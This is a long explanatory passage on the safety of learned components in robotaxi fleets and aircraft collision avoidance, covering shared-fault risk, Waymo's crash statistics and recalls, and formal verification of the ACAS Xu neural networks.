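Learned components may have contributed to the San Francisco stoppage. Waymo does not explain what makes a car request confirmation, but an uncertain result from a trained perception model could trigger a request. But the cars stopped to wait by design, and too few people were available to answer them. In Wuhan, the public evidence is too limited to identify any component as the cause. A robotaxi fleet with entirely hand-written software could fail in the same ways.

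The cars in one fleet share software, a limited number of remote staff and, usually, servers for some functions. A power cut or a storm can put hundreds of them into the same unusual situation within an hour, even if none of them is faulty. Cars waiting for an answer from the remote staff can then block others that could handle a traffic light that has lost power.

The effect of a shared fault is easy to miss in averages. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a fault that stops it once in 10,000 hours, independently of the others. On average, 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 cars stop each hour. Now suppose instead that the cars have no faults of their own, but all need one server that fails once in 10,000 hours. The average is still 0.1 cars an hour, but the stops all come together:

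| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars stopped per hour | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cars stopped at a time | Nearly always 1 | 1,000 |
| Average time between events | 10 hours | 10,000 hours, or about 14 months |
| Time for 20 crews to remove the cars, at half an hour each | 30 minutes | 25 hours |

If faults were independent, ten or more cars would stop within the same hour less than once in four trillion years. An operator who planned on that assumption would need only one crew and would have no reason to prepare for a stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

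Experience may not reveal the difference in time. A fleet with the shared fault has about a 42 per cent chance of getting through its first year without a failure, and if it did, it would look safer that year than the fleet with independent faults. Crash rates per mile, such as those Waymo publishes, would likewise not reflect the risk of a shared failure that has not yet happened.

Real fleets have both kinds of fault. Engineers often use β for the share of a unit's failures that affect all the units together. If β is 1 per cent in this example, the whole fleet stops once in a million hours, or about 114 years. With 100 such fleets around the world, one would stop about every 14 months.

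### When stopping is not safe

A robotaxi that stops in the middle lane of a ring road is unsafe, because every approaching driver must notice it in time. A loaded lorry at 80 km/h needs about 83 metres to stop if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and it brakes at 5 m/s². If the vehicle in front of the lorry swerves around the robotaxi at the last moment, the lorry driver may first see the robotaxi when it is much closer than that.

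When a self-driving car cannot continue, it should reach what the industry usually calls a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from J3016, the standard from the engineering society SAE that also defines the levels of driving automation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as such a condition. He says a system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, which requires a person ready to take over. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as level 4, which does not.

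Zhu makes a similar point about Wuhan, where he thinks the cars should have been able to pull over. This is harder on an elevated road without a hard shoulder, where the safest action may be to drive slowly to the next exit. To do that, a car needs working perception and control, which it would still have if it had lost only its connection. Stopping at once makes more sense if the car can no longer detect the road, so the two failures need different stopping rules.

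Other drivers can pass one robotaxi stopped at a junction, but five stopped there can block it. Stopping may therefore be reasonable for each car individually, even when the stopped cars together close the road.

### How such a fault could kill many people

The documented harms are collisions without reported injuries, passengers stuck in traffic for up to two hours, and delays to one ambulance and two fire crews. Neither SFCTA nor KQED reports a death from the San Francisco delays. Worse outcomes are conjecture, but some would have required only small changes to what happened.

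On high-speed roads, the main danger is that another vehicle hits a stopped car. The lack of reported injuries in Wuhan is reassuring, but 100 stops is a small sample. If nobody is hurt in 100 independent stops, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 injuries per 100 stops, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. At that rate, 1,000 cars stopping in similar places would lead to about 30 injuries. Ten deaths would probably require faster traffic, fog or a crash involving a full bus.

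Blocked roads could kill more people in a disaster. Koopman asked Fortune to imagine an earthquake instead of the power cut, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. An earthquake would injure many people at once and could damage the mobile networks that the cars need to get help, so a 40-minute delay could affect many ambulances rather than one.

Stopped robotaxis could also trap people during an evacuation. Suppose a wildfire will reach a town's only exit road in 90 minutes. If the road has two outbound lanes that each carry 1,500 cars an hour, 4,500 cars can get out. If stopped robotaxis block one lane from the start, only 2,250 can. People might push the robotaxis aside or drive around them, so the danger is greatest on a narrow road or where many robotaxis stand close together. Investigators would find it hard to determine how many of the dead would have escaped on a clear road.

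A bad software update could be more lethal than a fleet stopping together, because it could make the cars drive wrongly. For example, a new perception model might miss stationary lorries in low sun, as Tesla's cameras have missed vehicles in glare. The number of crashes would depend on how many cars had the update and how quickly the operator withdrew it. Suppose the fault causes one severe crash per 1,000 hours of driving, and the operator needs five hours after the first crash to connect it with the update and stop the cars. There would be about five more crashes in a fleet of 1,000 cars and about 500 in a fleet of 100,000, which could easily kill more than ten people. The Wuhan and San Francisco incidents show that an operator can take a long time to respond, though neither is evidence that an update has caused crashes in this way.

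### Defences

Staged updates limit the damage from a bad version. If the operator in the last example first installed the update on 10 cars, it could expect one severe crash in 100 hours, and few or no others before it withdrew the update. But a trial on 10 cars catches only faults that appear in ordinary driving. Waymo's confirmation step had worked for years, and a short trial on a normal day would not have revealed the backlog. To find such a problem, an operator has to simulate a city-wide emergency or practise for one. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Koopman wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills with city officials.

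A fleet could also run two different versions of its software, so that a fault in one would leave half the cars working. This would roughly double the testing, and two perception models trained on the same data may still make the same error. It would not help if both versions relied on a server that failed, or if cars running either version had to wait for the same remote staff.

With local fallback, each car would carry enough software and map data to finish its trip or reach a safe parking place without outside help if it lost its connection. The connection would improve the service, but safety would not depend on it. Smith also asks whether Waymo's cars can use several mobile networks, or something other than a mobile network, when one fails.

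Waymo's staff are now alerted when cars suddenly send more requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of these requests and cross more junctions without human confirmation. This should reduce blocked streets, but it also removes a check that may sometimes have caught a real mistake. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often remote staff had told a car not to go.

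Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Fleet size matters because a shared fault that tow trucks could handle if it stopped 20 cars can close a city's roads if it stops 2,000. California has since required companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and allowed local officials to order robotaxis out of an emergency zone electronically, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Such an order can clear a street only if the cars can still receive it and move.

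## Waymo's crash record and the faults that outlasted repair

Waymo, whose cars blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut, also has the most closely studied crash record of any driverless service. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 1,020. Two faults that appeared in the last year of that period hardly affect these figures. Some cars drove past school buses while children were getting on or off, and others drove into floodwater.

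### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares several outcomes, in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals follow from the crash counts, assuming the human rate is exact. The last row is the least certain because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers.

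Much of the reduction in injury crashes comes from intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 2 that involved no other road user, compared with an expected 72. The reduction was proportionally smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169.

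The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and state estimates of the distance people drive. Waymo's analysts counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars mostly use, and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. They did not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

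Waymo also raised the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, because US government researchers estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes never reach the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo made no such correction for airbags or serious injuries, so those rows may understate its advantage.

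Waymo's own researchers developed these methods and published them in peer-reviewed journals. One of the papers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), analysed 56.7 million miles and found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. Other researchers can check the crash counts against reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, but the mileage comes from Waymo alone.

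### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, used a different method to compare the same fleet with human drivers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 that involved Waymo and other companies. They read the written accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles.

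The resulting crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers (ratio 0.32, 95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The study also helps to explain the smaller gain in front-to-rear crashes. In two-vehicle crashes of this kind, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times, and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice.

The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, but based on just two crashes.

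IIHS and Waymo also use very different injury-crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. IIHS used a rate for the wider urban area, 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo used 6.71. The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the difference, and much of the rest probably comes from the weight Waymo gives to dense districts. This weighting makes sense if its cars mostly drive there, but the estimated percentage reduction in crashes depends strongly on the choice of baseline. Even with the lower human rate, IIHS found 76 per cent fewer injury crashes for Waymo in San Francisco.

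About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint covering all US operators, estimated the size of this effect. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of the human-driven crashes in that comparison, 28 per cent of the driverless crashes, and 44 per cent of the driverless crashes with people in the car. Empty cars therefore explained about 42 per cent of the gap in how often a crash caused an injury. They cannot explain Waymo's airbag figures, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

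Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than average human drivers on the city streets where they operate. Waymo and IIHS used different methods to select crashes and build the human baseline, and both found large reductions.

The average driver is a modest standard, however, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below that average does not make a fleet "safe". The evidence also covers only certain roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Other operators publish too little mileage data for anyone to calculate comparable rates. IIHS's president, David Harkey, warned that the federal reporting system could not continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

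Crash rates also miss errors that happen not to cause a crash. Waymo counts only crashes in which its own car made contact with something, as police records do. These statistics leave out delayed ambulances and cars that illegally pass a school bus without hitting a child.

### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side. In 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus as students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October and thought earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were already covering about two million miles a week.

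Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a function to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After this change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

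Most of the fleet received the new version in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles, and it filed the recall in December. By then it knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes a more cautious statement that Waymo believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance. By early January, the Austin school district knew of 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according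 to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another such incident, on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before a remote worker in Michigan answered "No", although the stop arms were out and the red lights were flashing. The Waymo then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

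This was probably not the fault that Waymo's recall was meant to fix. The car stopped correctly, and the NTSB describes it as moving again only after the remote worker gave the wrong answer. Asking a remote worker was a safeguard for when the software could not interpret the scene, but here it gave the software wrong information. A rule that the car stay stopped unless its own software could confirm that the signals were off would have kept it from passing the bus, but would also leave some cars stuck beside parked buses.

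Human drivers often break the same law, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do before deciding on the recall. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger cars. Unlike those drivers, who each made a separate choice, Waymo's cars share their software.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the reported incidents occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete.

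The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents. It was completed eight weeks after the first known case, and the new investigation began about 50 weeks later. If each period had the same number of incidents, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 84 per cent. The fall per mile could have been larger because the fleet had also grown, with Waymo later reporting more than four million miles a week. School holidays would partly offset this.

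The illegal passes continued after the update. Some later cases may involve the original fault, and others may involve a different software error or a wrong answer from remote staff. Each cause would need its own repair, and NHTSA's investigation has not gone far enough to show how common each one is.

No child has been hurt in the reported incidents so far, but more cars would mean more chances for a fatal one. If a fleet made 50 illegal passes a year and one in 500 killed a child, the fleet would cause one death every ten years on average. A fleet a hundred times larger with the same fault would cause ten deaths a year. Those deaths would happen in separate places, but together they would count as a mass-fatality accident under the definition used here.

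### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, at about 40 mph. The next month Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, as the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports. The company tightened its restrictions on driving in bad weather, changed its maps and installed interim updates.

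Less than two weeks after the recall announcement, Waymo suspended service in Dallas, Houston, Austin and three other cities. Videos had shown two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo had believed it could correct the software without interrupting service. By August it was operating again in Dallas and Houston, where it announced that anyone could now book a ride.

Weather restrictions and map changes can keep a car away from a flood without improving its ability to recognise one. They are useful because they don't depend on the perception software, but they fail when water appears where the operator did not expect it. A camera may show the water's surface clearly but give little indication of its depth.

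A flash flood can also reach many cars at once. One robotaxi usually carries fewer than ten people, but ten could die if several occupied cars followed the same route into a flooded underpass. An operator could reduce this danger by closing the route to the whole fleet as soon as one car reports water there.

### How much of the driver is learned

Waymo's documents do not establish that a learned component caused either fault. The recall filing gives the purpose of the changed prediction method but does not specify whether it was a neural network or hand-written code. Waymo's researchers have published neural networks that predict how other road users will move, so the method may well have been learned.

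According to the filing, the corrected software no longer puts moving out of a bus's way ahead of waiting for a school bus. Both the function that moved the cars and the priority it was given could have been either hand-written or learned. Published accounts of the floods describe the cars' behaviour and the new restrictions, but not which part of the software failed.

Waymo's crash statistics measure the performance of the whole service, including its sensors, hand-written code, learned models and remote staff. A low crash rate is therefore evidence that learned components can be part of a safe system, but not that any one of them would be safe without the rest.

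### Why a learned driver is hard to repair

The cars passed school buses because of how the function for clearing the way interacted with the new predictions. The function had not caused this behaviour before August 2025, and the new predictions may have been better than the old ones in most traffic. Engineers who tested each part separately might have found nothing wrong with either. Interactions like this can cause faults with or without machine learning.

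In a neural network, many functions share the same adjustable numbers, so there may be no single place to make a correction. In an invented example, a small model decides whether a car is blocking another vehicle. It adds 0.3 if the other vehicle is large, 0.4 if it has flashing red lights and 0.2 if it is moving, then subtracts 0.5. If the result is above zero, the car moves out of the way.

For a stopped school bus with flashing lights, the result is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the car wrongly drives on. To correct this, the engineers retrain the model on school buses. Training changes every number that contributed to the error. Suppose it lowers the values for size and flashing lights by 0.15 each and increases the amount subtracted by 0.15:

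| Situation | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| School bus, stopped, lights flashing | 0.2: drives on (wrong) | −0.25: waits (right) |
| Fire engine, approaching, lights flashing | 0.4: moves away (right) | −0.05: waits (wrong) |
| Parked lorry, no lights | −0.2: waits (right) | −0.5: waits (right) |

The car now waits for school buses but blocks fire engines. A test with only school buses and parked lorries would not reveal the new fault. If the engineers thought of fire engines, they could add them to the training data and find numbers that work for all three. But nobody can list every situation a real network will meet, so engineers can't be sure they have tested every behaviour that retraining changed.

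A hand-written rule that a car must never pass an extended stop arm would be easier to check. It would leave the network unchanged, so it could not make the car block a fire engine unless both rules applied at once. But perception software would still have to detect the stop arm. The car's question on 12 January suggests that its software was unsure about the signals, and the rule would have worked then only if it also required the car to wait when the software was unsure.

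Software repairs are easier to distribute than mechanical ones, but a faulty update can spread just as fast as a correction. Waymo installed the school-bus correction on its whole fleet in 12 days, and no owner had to take a car to a workshop.

### How much driving would prove a low failure rate

Fault-free driving, however long it lasts, can only put an upper limit on the likely rate of dangerous failures. If these failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which drops to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. So n hours without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

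A fleet would need to drive 3 billion hours without a dangerous failure to show a rate of such failures below one in a billion hours, the strict target for critical aircraft systems. That would take 3,000 cars running 12 hours a day about 228 years. At an average of 20 mph, they would cover 60 billion miles.

Ordinary road deaths are much more frequent, so testing for them requires less driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a required distance of about 275 million miles without a death, or about 14 million hours at 20 mph. The strict target requires about 220 times as much driving.

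Waymo's fleet, driving more than four million miles a week, would have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026. The 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths over that distance, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles.

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. According to IIHS, human drivers had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so they would have had 1.1 in the 50 million miles it studied. Waymo's cars had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

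At that human rate, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's total for serious injuries and deaths combined is about three, so it has had at most three fatal crashes if that count is complete. This suggests fewer deaths, but a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 per cent of the time.

The same rule applies to test cases. If new software handles 10,000 recorded school-bus encounters without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a fleet that met 5,000 stopped school buses a week would illegally pass one or two of them. This limit holds only if the recordings are a fair sample of the buses the fleet will meet.

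### What a good average supports

Some accidents with many deaths are extreme versions of ordinary crashes, such as a car pulling out in front of a coach. Waymo's fleet has 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, so it will probably cause fewer of these accidents too, at least on city streets.

Waymo's mileage alone sets only a weak limit on how often its cars might cause an accident with ten or more deaths. If they have caused none in 271.3 million miles, the true rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles, which is more than two a year at four million miles a week. That many is unlikely, because a single car rarely kills ten people, but that judgement comes from knowledge of cars and roads, not from Waymo's mileage.

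Waymo pools crash data from different software versions because each has too few miles for a useful comparison, and this pooling adds another uncertainty. The version with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about seven weeks, during which the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles. Human drivers would have had about three crashes with serious injuries over that distance. Even a record with no serious injuries or deaths would barely have shown that this version was safer than human drivers, and it would have provided almost no evidence about the risk of deaths.

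Miles driven are the wrong measure of risk from faults that many cars share. The 829 Waymo cars in San Francisco's blacked-out area provided one test of how the fleet handles a large power cut, not 829 independent tests. If a fleet came through five city-wide emergencies without causing a death, the chance of deaths in the next one could still be as high as 45 per cent.

Driverless cars could save more lives in everyday driving than a rare disaster would take. At the rate for human drivers in the IIHS study, a fleet driving four million miles a week would have about 46 fatal crashes in ten years. Preventing 80 per cent of them would save about 37 lives, if each crash would have killed one person. Waymo's record cannot yet rule out a shared fault that kills ten people once a decade, which would leave most of that gain, or one that kills 50, which would more than erase it.

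## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Waymo's mileage sets only a weak limit on how often its cars might cause a rare, severe accident. Formal verification can do better because a proof also covers untested inputs. Researchers have tried it most persistently on a set of small neural networks that compute when an unmanned aircraft should turn away from another.

Large airliners carry a conventional collision-avoidance system called TCAS. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, estimates when each will be closest, and tells the pilots to climb or descend if one will pass too near. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

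On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone, noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the crews received TCAS instructions, the Tupolev's to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, 69 of them in the Tupolev.

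The two TCAS units had given compatible instructions, which would probably have separated the aircraft if both crews had obeyed. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when its instructions conflict with a controller's. This helps prevent another collision like the one at Überlingen, but it also makes a wrong TCAS instruction more dangerous.

### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS X is a newer family of collision-avoidance systems, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. The engineers built a model of how encounters unfold, with penalties for near collisions and for needless alerts, rather than writing rules for each situation. A program then worked backwards through the model to score every possible instruction in every situation. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the instruction with the best score.

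For horizontal manoeuvres, the table has seven inputs:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 0 to 60,760 feet (18.5 km) |
| Direction of the other aircraft | −180 to 180 degrees |
| Heading of the other aircraft, relative to one's own | −180 to 180 degrees |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet a second |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 0 to 1,200 feet a second |
| Time until the two are at the same height | Nine values from 0 to 100 seconds |
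| Previous instruction | Five values |

The five possible instructions are a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second, and "clear of conflict", which requires no action.

The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it to 120 million situations, but with five scores for each, it still needed more than 2 gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that this was too much for the certified computers in existing aircraft, so they aimed for less than 120 megabytes. Certifying new hardware would have been slow and expensive.

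They therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes, but computing the scores took 50 times as long as looking them up in the table. The system may have to consider 30 other aircraft within a second, so they replaced the network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of the nine time values and five previous instructions. Each small network takes the other five inputs and outputs five scores. In the version that other researchers later verified, each network has six hidden layers of 50 units. Together the 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

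The training had to preserve the order of the scores as well as their size, because where two instructions score almost equally, a tiny error can change a left turn to a right turn. With an ordinary measure of error, the single large network matched the table's turning instructions only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent by penalising errors more heavily when they could change the order. Over the whole table, where most situations need no turn, the network's instruction still differed from the table's in about 2 per cent of cases, or 2.4 million situations.

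When the networks give a different instruction from the table, it is not necessarily a worse one. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final 45 networks had a near-collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table. This difference is probably too small to mean much. An earlier set of small networks, tested before the developers improved the training data, had a rate of 1.846 in 10,000, about 25 per cent higher than the table's.

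The networks appear never to have entered service. The published studies describe them as a prototype, and none mentions an aircraft that regularly flies with them. In 2018 Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented". *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) still treated the networks as an early design.

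### Proving a property by hand

Each unit in these networks multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z). The function max(0, z), also used in the water-tank example, is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise.

Here is an invented network with two such units. Its input x is how far an oncoming aircraft is to the right of a drone's path, in kilometres (negative if it is to the left). Its output m is the score for turning minus the score for flying straight on, so the drone turns whenever m is positive.

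- a = max(0, x + 1)
- b = max(0, 1 − x)
- m = 5 − a − b

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the drone turns for every x from −3 to 3. Testing individual values cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many. A quick estimate also fails. Over this range, a and b can each be as large as 4, so the estimate gives a lower bound for m of 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. This bound is too low, because a reaches 4 only at x = 3 and b only at x = −3.

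The engineer can avoid the problem by splitting the range according to which units are active. Within each case, both max functions disappear and m follows a straight line, so its lowest value is at one end of the case:

| Unit a | Unit b | Values of x | Formula for m | Lowest m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Between −1 and 1 | 5 − (x + 1) − (1 − x) = 3 | 3 |
| Active | Inactive | 1 to 3 | 5 − (x + 1) = 4 − x | 1 |
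| Inactive | Active | −3 to −1 | 5 − (1 − x) = 4 + x | 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | None | – | – |

The margin is therefore at least 1 everywhere in the range, so the drone always turns. If the engineer had asked for a turn out to 5 kilometres, the same method would have produced a counterexample such as x = 4.5, where the margin is −0.5 and the drone flies straight.

Each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so the 300 units of one ACAS Xu network give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such rapid growth in the worst case.

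### What Reluplex proved

Most cases don't need checking. In the small example, once x is below −1, unit b must be active, so the engineer can skip the case where it is inactive. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, skips cases in the same way on a larger scale. It starts from the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, and looks for an input that would violate the property. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input, then corrects these mismatches one unit at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the others were often tight enough to settle them.

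Earlier specialised tools had managed networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including these:

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | True for 41; no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | True for 1; false for 35 | 23 hours |
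| Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | True for all | 11 hours |
| Aircraft close and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | True | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | 1 | False | 11 hours |

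The runs that gave an answer took about ten days of computing in total. According to Katz and colleagues, the 35 violations were harmless. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous instruction, even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the error was in the property being checked.

The violation in the last row was a real error. For one input, the network's instruction differed from the lookup table's, which confirmed a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations. The researchers planned to correct it by retraining the network. But retraining can change other behaviour, as the school-bus example showed, so somebody would then have to repeat the proofs.

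### What current tools can do

Newer tools split less often because they start with better estimates. The quick estimate above treated a and b as independent, while a better one bounds each unit by a straight line in x. For x between −3 and 3, a never exceeds ⅔(x + 3) and b never exceeds ⅔(3 − x). The two lines add up to 4, so m is at least 5 − 4 = 1, which proves the property without any split.

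The program α,β-CROWN combines such linear bounds with case splits and runs them in parallel on graphics processors. It ranked first among 13 tools in the latest verification competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one and deducts nothing for running out of time, so the scoring rewards caution.

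The ACAS Xu networks are still among the competition's test problems, but the organisers allow at most six hours for the whole set. Other problems involve much larger networks, including VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. A network's inclusion shows only that researchers consider it worth attempting. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. If the question concerns tiny changes to one picture, most units stay either active or inactive throughout, so few need splitting. A question about every position of another aircraft within 18 kilometres can be harder, even for a small network.

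### From the network to the aircraft

A proof that a network will command a turn does not show that the turn will avoid a collision. The turn may come too late or go the wrong way, and the network may command a different one a second later. The proof also assumes that the inputs are correct, but MCAS's fatal commands were based on a wrong angle-of-attack reading. Aircraft can also collide when the instructions are correct but one crew does not follow them, as happened at Überlingen.

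Engineers call a statement about a single output an open-loop property. A closed-loop property concerns the whole sequence of outputs, in which each instruction moves the aircraft and so changes the next input. Bak and Tran set out to prove the most important closed-loop property, that the aircraft never come too close. They generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a near collision as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet (152 metres) with no vertical separation.

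Instead of following every possible encounter forwards, they worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Round all positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer can simply run it on each one.
2. Divide all possible near collisions into small groups, about 1.27 million at the first attempt.
3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keep only the situations in which the network would really have given the instruction that leads to the collision.
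4. Repeat this until no earlier situation remains, which proves the group safe, or until the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active.
5. If a route to a collision remains, replay it with the original network and without rounding.

The search usually found a route to a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed when Bak and Tran replayed the route. In one encounter, a slow drone began to turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range but still did not get away in time. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying case, a faster aircraft approached from behind. The drone was already moving out of the aircraft's path when the networks turned it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

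In a third encounter, the instruction changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the direction of the other aircraft passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. An engineer could remove it by, for example, giving the network the sine and cosine of the direction, which change smoothly.

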